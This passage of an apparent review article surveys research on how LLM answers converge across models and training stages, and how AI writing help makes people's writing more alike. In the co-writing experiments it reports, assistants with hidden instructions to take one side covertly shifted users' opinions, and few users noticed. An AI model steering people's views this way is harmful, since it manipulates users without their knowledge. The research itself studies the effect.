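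In 28 categories, the most common answer made up at least 80% of all the models' answers. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees, hammer for 95% of the tools and carrot for 92% of the vegetables. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. Virtue was the most varied category, with honesty the most common answer at 23%. When told only to "Pick a word", the models gave "serendipity" 46% of the time.

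Of the words given, the modal answer was the most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so word frequency alone does not explain the pattern. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet it made up only four of 828 vegetable answers. The one-word limit does not create the pattern either. When Parikh let models reply at any length, oak still made up 95% of the trees named.

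To compare models, Parikh scored how unusual each one's answers were, using a measure called answer-choice surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂((c + 1) / (N + V))

Here c is the number of times the other models gave the same answer, N is the total number of answers from the other models, and V is the number of different answers in the whole pool. The added 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave that answer.

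Suppose a model replied to "Pick a word" with "serendipity" seven times and "apple" once. The other models gave 808 answers, 43 of which were "apple", and the pool contained 122 different words. The score for "apple" is −log₂(44/930), or 4.4 bits. "Serendipity", which the others gave 365 times, scores −log₂(366/930), or 1.3 bits. Each extra bit halves an answer's likelihood among the other models, so "apple" is roughly eight times rarer than "serendipity". A model's overall score is the average over its answers to all the prompts.

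The scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Most of the lowest scores came from mainstream assistants with heavy post-training. Among the 87 models from larger developers, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses in 31 categories, compared with 15 categories among the 18 smaller, specialised and community-made models. Participants who use a popular chatbot are therefore getting answers from the less varied group of models.

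The models' less common answers were also alike. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it chose mustard 91% of the time, and when it named an inventor other than Edison, it chose Tesla 95% of the time. Someone who rejects one chatbot's suggestion and consults a second may get the same second choice as everyone else.

For a human comparison, Parikh used records of an older psychology task in which American undergraduates listed as many members of a category as they could. The first item on each list counts as that student's answer. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that the two studies share. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students listed oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students, but it made up only three of the models' 828 answers.

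The biggest exception was "Name a country". About two thirds of the students named their own, the United States, while the models gave it only twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over places such as Japan, France and Canada. People's answers can also cluster when they share a circumstance. When participants let a chatbot answer, the data lose these clusters too, and can become more varied but less accurate.

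This comparison is looser than Wenger and Kenett's. The students wrote lists around 2004, while the models gave one word each time in 2026, and many of the shared categories have an obvious leading answer. Each model also answered eight times, while each student counts once. But the gap remains when only one answer per model is counted. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students'. A group more diverse than American undergraduates would probably vary more, which would widen the gap.

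### Can a different prompt restore variety?

Participants can ask a chatbot for a less predictable answer than its default one. Jiang's and Schaeffer's teams also disagree about how much this helps.

Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called min-p, which changes how software chooses among a model's likely next words. The answers were still very similar, and the team concluded that a general solution would have to come from how models are trained. Schaeffer and colleagues object that other sampling methods might work even though this one failed. They also point to an earlier reanalysis of the original human evaluations of min-p, which found no sign that it increases variety. If it doesn't, its failure here is only weak evidence against other sampling methods.

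They then compared the plain request for a metaphor with five alternative prompts, such as instructions to avoid clichés, draw on an unexpected field, or steer away from what most language models would write. All five made the embeddings more spread out on most of the measures. The most effective prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the embeddings vary in.

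The evidence that the models produced more ideas is weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling LLM could classify. But the answers it could not classify rose from 20% to around 40% of the total, and the number of distinct ideas did not increase significantly. Some of the gain in variety may come from more elaborate wording. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the metaphors were good.

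In their strongest instructions, Wenger and Kenett told models to be as novel as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models on the Alternative Uses Task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people, who were given no such encouragement. Asking for originality may have limited effects because different models can settle on the same unusual answers. In an earlier round of Parikh's study with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain prompt, but 44% of the answers were durian and the top three fruits made up 84%.

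Prompting can therefore make answers more varied, and Schaeffer's team is right that retraining is not the only option. In a survey, though, the variety depends on what participants type into the model. Those who paste in the question unchanged will get the default answers, which are the least varied.

### Is the gap growing?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend in 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the Alternative Uses Task and the 100 prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study. They divided the release dates into nine periods and measured the distance between the answers of models from the same period but different providers.

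On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. The drop on the other prompts was much smaller, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the result didn't depend on providers with many models, the team randomly drew one model per provider in each period and fitted a trend line. They repeated this 1,000 times, and every line sloped downwards. But each model answered each prompt only once, so the data cannot show whether individual models also became more repetitive.

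Parikh found a weaker pattern. Among 58 models from six major lineages, later releases tended to have lower surprisal, with a correlation of −0.27. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. However, the mix of small and flagship models changes over time. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

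That result averages over model families that moved in different directions. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist across releases. Claude did too until its fifth generation, when several releases moved away from the consensus. DeepSeek moved in both directions. With Claude left out, the correlation is −0.40 even after adjusting for model size, but Parikh chose that test after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence. The census does not rule out a decline, but any decline has not affected every developer's models.

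The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Most importantly, Patel and colleagues score the meaning of whole texts, while Parikh counts exact matches between single words. Patel and colleagues also compare each model with its contemporaries without separating small models from flagships, so part of the decline they report could come from a changing mix of the two. They include models from 2023, whereas most of the models in the census are recent. Parikh compares each model with a pool from all periods, but this seems to matter little, since the ranking of models barely changed when the pool gave older and newer models equal weight.

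Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, show how much the choice of measure can matter. They took one open model per year from each of five families, from 2024 to 2026, and applied 25 measures to the same answers. These are some of the changes in the average distance between models:

| What the measure compares | Change, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
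| Meaning of the whole answer (embeddings) | −10.0% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared sequences of words (Rouge-L) | +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Standard closing phrases | +169.0% |

The models converged about as one would expect from Patel's results when their answers were compared using embeddings, but the individual sentences in those answers had less in common than before. An embedding of a whole text mainly captures its theme, so two answers can score as more similar while making different points.

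To check which measure to trust, Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Their ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.61 with the sentence-by-sentence measure and at 0.42 with embeddings. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it two out of five. The sample is small, and the five model families are open models of modest size, not the assistants that most people use. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat falling embedding distances as proof that different models increasingly offer the same ideas.

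There is stronger evidence that each model's own answers are becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues found a significant change within models on 22 measures, and on 17 of these the answers became more alike. If most participants in a study use the same chatbot, their answers could become more uniform even while answers from different chatbots become less alike.

None of these trend studies followed human answers over the same years. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) tracked both human and model writing for news, comparing two generations of models with news text from two periods. The human text stayed about as varied, while the 2025 assistants used less varied grammar and vocabulary than both the older models and the journalists. The gap has therefore grown, at least in this genre.

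*SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, seems to contradict this on vocabulary. Every model used a wider range of words than the human texts it was meant to match, which included office emails and social media posts. For emails, where lengths were most comparable, the models scored between 107.3 and 149.8, compared with 101.5 for the human writers. The results may differ partly because journalists are a more demanding comparison than people writing to colleagues. The score also measures variety within each text, not between texts. If a hundred participants submitted the same paragraph with a wide vocabulary, their average score would still be high.

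## Why does training make a model's answers alike?

Developers train a chatbot in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Each stage can make answers more alike, and researchers disagree about which one contributes most.

### From text predictor to assistant

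In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text by many authors. Its predictions score best when the probability of each continuation matches how often people write it. If half of the writers who begin "The best use for an empty lot is" propose a garden and a fifth propose parking, the ideal prediction is 50% for the garden and 20% for parking. Pretraining leaves some answers more probable than others without pushing the model towards a single one, and later stages can magnify those differences.

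A base model's answers also depend heavily on the surrounding words. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) had models pick random numbers and started their replies for them in 100 different ways, from "Yeet! The number is literally" to "According to my calculations, the number is". When the task was to pick a digit, a base model favoured 7 after one opening and 1 after another.

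The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example requests paired with good replies. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but from a much narrower set of texts, many of them written by other LLMs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that two LLMs wrote about 2.3 million of the example replies for one version of Olmo 3, a family of open models. A model that accurately imitates those two LLMs also picks up their limited range. The examples teach it to reply in the single voice of a helpful assistant instead of the many voices in the pretraining text. Chat software also surrounds each request with fixed markers that show who is speaking, and Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make answers to open-ended requests more alike.

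In preference training, people or other LLMs compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to give higher scores, called rewards, to the replies raters prefer. They then train the LLM to write replies that get high rewards. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the LLM directly on the comparisons. Some models then go through a final round of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics.

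The usual reward scores each reply separately, so a model gets no extra reward for giving different users different answers. Standard comparisons can also create a ranking where none exists, because they have a winner and a loser even when a rater likes the garden and the playground equally. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) mentions newer versions of DPO that allow ties.

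### What the reward does to probabilities

If only the reward counted, the ideal model would always give the highest-scoring reply. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then aims for the highest average value of

reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

The old probability is the answer's probability before reward training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is

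new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The second formula follows from the first. If the value in the first formula were higher for the garden than for the playground, moving a little probability from the playground to the garden would raise the average. So when the model reaches its best result, the value must be the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability gives the second formula.

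A small difference in reward can have a large effect on how likely a model is to give an answer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) sets β at 0.05. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, it ends up 7.4 times as likely as the other, or 88% against 12%. Answers that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so three answers with equal rewards and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 should keep those probabilities.

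### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters don't reward equally good answers equally. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process, so raters may slightly favour conventional text. The researchers call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log(old probability)

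Here the old probability stands in for how typical an answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula turns the bias into an exponent:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

When the answers are equally good, the last term is the same for all of them and has no effect on their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which widens the gaps between likely and unlikely answers. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3:

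| Equally good answer | Old probability | Cubed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| Playground | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Parking | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Dividing each cubed value by their sum, 0.16, gives the new probabilities. If two residents ask the model separately, the chance that they get the same proposal rises from 38% to 64%, even though a garden is no better than the other proposals.

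To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each made up of two replies to the same request that had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These figures can't be combined with the β from Kirk's experiment, because the rewards are on different scales and Zhang's team averaged the log probabilities over the length of each reply.

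The test result has another possible explanation. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and the more predictable one may be easier to follow. If so, raters would be rewarding a real merit, and using more careful raters wouldn't solve the problem. Replacing human raters with LLMs may not solve it either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which LLM judges favoured text that was easy for them to predict, whoever had written it.

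### Which stage removes the most variety?

Early evidence suggested that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues studied models based on LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, that summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions. They collected 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the outputs varied in phrasing, meaning and logic. The RLHF models' outputs varied substantially less than those of models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, though the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input. The study didn't compare these models with versions from before fine-tuning, so it didn't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed.

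Some developers now publish a copy of their model from each training stage, so researchers can compare one stage with the next. Parikh and Samanta and colleagues place most of the loss of variety at supervised fine-tuning, as does *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), but *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) places it at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage responsible depends on the training data.

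| Study and model | Measure | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh, Olmo 3.1 32B | Answers matching the census's most common one | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Parikh, Tülu 3 8B | Same | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Fortier and colleagues, Olmo 3 32B | Average cosine similarity | – | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Fortier and colleagues, Tülu 3.1 8B | Same | – | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
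| Liu, Zephyr | Questions with ten similar answers out of ten | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | – |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | Variety of meaning, relative to the base model | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | Same | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

For the table's first two rows, Parikh gave each copy the census's 96 one-word prompts, 20 times each. The jump at fine-tuning is partly an artefact, because a base model often continues the text without answering the question, so Parikh also compared the models' probabilities for about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the census's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% expected by chance. In the largest model, fine-tuning didn't raise that figure, but it raised the top answer's share of the leading answers' combined probability from 44% to 58%.

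Samanta and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 random-choice tasks. After fine-tuning, all 100 openings led to nearly the same distribution of answers, and one opening had already produced a close match to it in the base model. Later training stages mostly concentrated the answers further on the same few options. The researchers also found a good match in the base model of a different family, which may help explain why chatbots from different companies give the same answers. The pattern was less clear for numbers from 1 to 500 than for dice and digits, so it may not extend fully to open-ended questions.

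Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can create a favourite answer. They trained a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The fine-tuned model still had favourites, most often comparing time to a river, doubt to a shadow and nostalgia to a photograph. The team then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of the answers. When it compared the topic to food, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model never repeated the comparison.

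The same researchers got base models to favour one answer strongly without any fine-tuning. When they began the model's reply with "Sure! Happy to help.", a single comparison made up 76% to 87% of the metaphors about time in each of three models. One model compared time to a river, and the other two compared it to a thief. Without the greeting, the metaphors were more varied.

Fortier and colleagues go too far in concluding that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify such habits but not introduce them. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, and a real training set can repeat an answer many times. Parikh also found a habit that seems to start with fine-tuning. In about 200 attempts at "Pick a word", the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity", the most common answer in the census. The fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time, more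 than any other word, though later training cut this to 2%. In part of the fine-tuning data, an artificial random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The model may have learned the habit from these examples, but nobody has tested this by removing them.

Liu's test is stricter than the others. A model answers each question ten times, and the question counts only if all ten answers are similar enough to form one group. A model could go from ten different answers to three during fine-tuning without affecting the count, so the test may miss much of the variety lost at that stage. But Liu also measured the models' average uncertainty about the next word, which fell by 10% at fine-tuning and by a further 26% at DPO. So DPO seems to have mattered more than fine-tuning in Zephyr, a small open model. It had much less effect in Tülu 3, where only 0.5% of questions got ten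 similar answers even after DPO and the final round of reinforcement learning.

Different measures can give different results even within one model family. DPO made Tülu's answers to open-ended requests more alike in Fortier's test, but made its one-word answers slightly less typical in Parikh's. After fine-tuning but before DPO, Tülu's answers had a similarity of 0.706, close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer's team found between answers with different ideas. If the two scales are comparable, Tülu's answers may still have been fairly varied at that stage.

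Karouzos and colleagues offer the most convincing explanation for the disagreement. They compared versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same three stages with different data. The Think version, which learned from two LLMs, lost 62% of the base model's variety at fine-tuning, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct version learned from more sources and lost more at DPO, but ended up with about as little variety. Its training started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its broader examples restored some variety, which DPO then removed.

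Other versions of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. They kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety. But they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think version, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Opinion questions have no wrong answers, and the losses there were among the largest. On a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, the Think version lost 78% of its variety. The wording often became more varied while the meaning became less varied. This matches Xu and Malkin's drone survey, where the suspected AI answers shared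 ideas more than words.

Developers' choices after pretraining can greatly affect how much a model's answers vary. Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census, V3-0324 and V3.2, descend from the same pretrained model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven. Pretraining seems to strongly influence which answer a model gives most often, and post-training how much more often it gives that answer than any other.

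### What a higher temperature can restore

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher one makes them more even, and a lower one makes the most likely words even more likely. If software could do this to the probabilities of whole answers, a temperature of 3 would reverse the cubing in the example and restore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

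The software applies the temperature to one word (or part of a word) at a time. Raising it makes every unlikely word more likely, including those that make no sense, and one bad word can spoil the rest of a sentence. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier work in which higher temperature was only weakly linked to novelty and more strongly linked to incoherence.

Raising the temperature moderately makes answers somewhat more varied. When Fortier and colleagues raised the temperature of their fine-tuned model from 1.0 to 1.2, the most common comparison fell from an average of 39% of the metaphors to 28%, but it stayed the same for each of the five topics. In Liu's test, 62% of questions got ten similar answers at a temperature of 0.3, about 40% at 1.0 and still 38% at 1.5.

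Many users can't change the temperature anyway. Parikh used a program to request a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all randomness, from the services that supply the census's 105 models. The answers from 47 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, varied as much as before. Ordinary chat windows usually have no temperature setting.

### Asking for several answers at once

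Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. When asked for one joke, a model tends to give the most typical one, but a typical reply to a request for five contains different jokes. In creative writing tasks, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The models could therefore still produce many of the less common answers after post-training.

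Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers, using questions that have many. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the simple request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking for a list, although these questions had known sets of answers, unlike a request for a joke.

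A list helps because the model can take its earlier suggestions into account, which it can't do when ten residents ask the council's question in separate conversations. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that a model may be able to describe how answers should be distributed and still fail to reproduce that distribution one request at a time. For example, a chatbot might correctly estimate that 30% of residents want parking, yet recommend a garden to each resident who asks.

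A participant who pastes in a survey question gets one answer under the default settings, which can make it even more typical. Parikh tested 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned off. Under the default settings, 22 of them gave more conventional answers than with reasoning turned off, and the average surprisal was 1.54 bits instead of 2.10. But Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing the Think model's reasoning restored almost no variety, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

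Participants also have little reason to ask for alternatives, because they see only their own answer and it usually looks fine. Someone who asks for five proposals could choose the one closest to their own view, which would bring back some real differences between people. But someone in a hurry may copy the first one, which could easily be the garden proposal.

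## When a person writes with AI help, whose view comes through?

Some participants use a chatbot for help instead of copying its answer. They ask it for a starting idea or let it finish a sentence they have begun, then decide what to keep. Several research teams have tested whether people's writing stays varied when they work this way. These experiments either gave AI help to a randomly chosen group or compared the same writers with and without it, so the results can't simply reflect the kind of person who likes using AI.

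### An idea to start from

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. About 88% of those who could ask for an idea did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some of the writers had access to AI.

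Readers rated stories from the group with up to five AI ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unassisted stories. Usefulness here meant how well a story suited young readers and how likely it was to become a published book. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, enough to catch up with the highest scorers.

The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher in the group with one GPT-4 idea than in the unassisted group, and 0.72 points higher in the group with up to five. Each increase was about a tenth of the range of the unassisted stories' scores, which spanned 8.1 points. The assisted stories were also closer to the ideas that GPT-4 supplied.

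A resident who asks a chatbot what to do with an empty lot, and then writes to the council in their own words to propose the community garden it suggested, has used AI in much the same way. The chatbot may have suggested a community garden to everyone else who asked.

Later work mostly supports the same conclusion. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in which ideas people generated with ChatGPT were more similar in meaning than ideas people generated without it. It also cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024), in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. Those studies compared human essays with GPT-4 essays, so they provide less evidence about people writing with AI.

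*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment, comes closest to a counterexample. The researchers used ten AI personas to produce 300 varied story plots, then had people write stories with or without access to them. They suggest that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same kind of AI help, and that designers can avoid it. This is encouraging for people who build writing tools, but survey researchers can't control which assistant participants use, and most participants will not set up ten personas to answer one question.

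It is hard to predict from these experiments how large the effect will be in a new setting. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of tasks, users and AI systems, and develops models that predict how variety changes under different designs.

### Which part of the text is alike?

Padmakumar and He's experiment can help show whose view comes through, because their software recorded every keystroke and so let them separate the text each writer typed from the text the model supplied. They could also compare help from GPT-3, a base model, with help from InstructGPT, which was not a base model.

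Writers used the two models about equally, accepting roughly 70% of the suggestions from each, but only InstructGPT made the essays' main points significantly more alike. With GPT-3, the main points' average similarity was 0.158, close to the 0.154 for essays written alone. When a writer asked for help, the software offered five suggestions, and InstructGPT's were more similar to one another than GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11). AI help therefore doesn't have to make writing more alike, but people today write with post-trained assistants, not base models like GPT-3.

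The repeated phrases came mainly from InstructGPT. Padmakumar and He found that the five-word phrases people typed themselves were about as varied with a model's help as without it. They conclude that the help did not affect the writers' choice of words or their arguments.

The evidence about writers' wording is stronger than the evidence about their arguments. The model contributed about 40% of the main points in a typical assisted essay, and Padmakumar and He considered the writer's remaining points too different from a complete essay to compare with essays people wrote alone. They instead compared the remaining points of writers who used one model with those of writers who used the other, and found no difference. This comparison would have missed any influence on writers' thinking that was equally strong for both models.

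### Towards an American default

When assisted texts become more alike, they may also drift towards one group's way of writing. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

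Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 when written without AI and 0.54 when written with it. To find out which group's writing had shifted, the researchers compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. With AI, the Indians' writing came closer to the Americans' usual style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' writing came closer to the Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small. The statistical tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

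The researchers also trained a classifier to guess from an email which country its writer came from. It was right for 83% of unassisted emails, even though a request for leave gives a writer little reason to mention anything Indian or American. It was right for 60% of assisted emails, which is hardly better than guessing "India" for all of them (55%). Corrected grammar can't fully explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced grammatical errors by a similar amount in both groups.

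GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Indian writers mostly ignored these suggestions. Three of the 24 who wrote without AI chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who wrote with it, almost the same proportion. Their descriptions seem to have changed more than their choice of festival. One person writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An assisted writer called it "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could equally describe Christmas or Thanksgiving.

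AI help might not damage the results of a survey that only counts which festivals people prefer, but an anthropologist studying how families celebrate Diwali would lose most of the information they wanted.

### Can an assistant change the writer's mind?

Even if AI help changes what people write, they might still hold the same opinions afterwards. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. In their study, 1,506 people each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

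Participants who wrote with an assistant favourable to social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. When all participants later answered a survey question on the same subject without the assistant, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted answers against social media by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

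Laziness explains only part of the assistant's effect on the posts. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect was strongest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Few participants noticed the bias. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, more than half thought its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

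Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, so they could only compare groups. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues fixed this weakness in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first experiment, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group. In the second experiment, the team recorded participants' opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty weeks in advance. People who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its position,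 while the control group's opinions didn't change.

The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. About three quarters of the people who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

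Researchers don't yet know why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that earlier work gives little detail about how an assistant's ideas get into someone's writing. It's also unclear how long the shift lasts, because the follow-up measured only short-term effects.

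In both studies, the researchers told the assistant which side to take. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, so its influence is probably weaker on most subjects. But a chatbot that recommends a community garden to every resident is in effect taking a side on what to do with empty lots, even if nobody intended it to.

This matters for surveys that mix open-ended and fixed-choice questions. A participant might use a chatbot to explain their view of drones, then close it and rate drones on a five-point scale. The experiments suggest that the chatbot could still influence that rating.

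### Why participants ask for help

How much of this applies to real surveys depends on what participants want from an LLM. In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, the most common reason for using AI was help with expressing thoughts, but Zulkey reports that many people also said they used it when the instructions were unclear. The second reason is more worrying, because someone who doesn't understand a question may still submit a fluent answer.

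Many of the participants who never used AI gave moral reasons. They felt that using it would be cheating or would harm the research.

According to Xu and Malkin, Schirra and colleagues interviewed 17 people who take part in online studies and found that they used LLMs to polish answers rather than create them. Interviews can reveal a motive, but 17 are too few to show how common it is. Participants may also have understated their AI use, since polishing an answer is easier to admit to than having a chatbot invent it.

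Language probably also affects how much people rely on AI suggestions. In Agarwal's experiment, GPT-4o's suggestions made up 53% of the average Indian participant's text and 42% of the average American's. Agarwal and colleagues think that people who are not native English speakers may find such suggestions more appealing. If so, a researcher who discards every AI-assisted answer may lose more of the people who find it hard to write in English, which would make the sample less representative.

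### Is a polished answer still the participant's own?

One argument for allowing AI-assisted answers is that people already accept spellcheckers. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky's team asks whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic, and expects ideas about what is acceptable to change as LLMs become part of everyday writing. Some people may also express themselves better with help.

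There is good evidence that many writers feel this way. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom to rate how much they agreed with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph of at least 100 words about each one. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

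Participants preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so they weren't just saving themselves work. When asked why, they said in about half of these cases, or about a third of all cases, that the AI version better reflected their opinion.

However, participants edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually just slightly, and it gave readers a different impression of them than their own writing did. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, the same writers came across as more confident, more optimistic and more extreme in their politics, but less angry. Ratings of the assisted paragraphs also varied less than ratings of the unassisted ones on 22 of the 29 traits, partly because AI made the biggest difference to people whose own paragraphs made a weak impression. Writers who had seemed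 unsure of themselves gained 18.3 points for confidence on a 100-point scale, while those who had already seemed confident gained 2.6.

The size of the change depended on what the writer had given the chatbot:

| What the chatbot received | Average change in readers' ratings, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only a rating of agreement | 10.5 |
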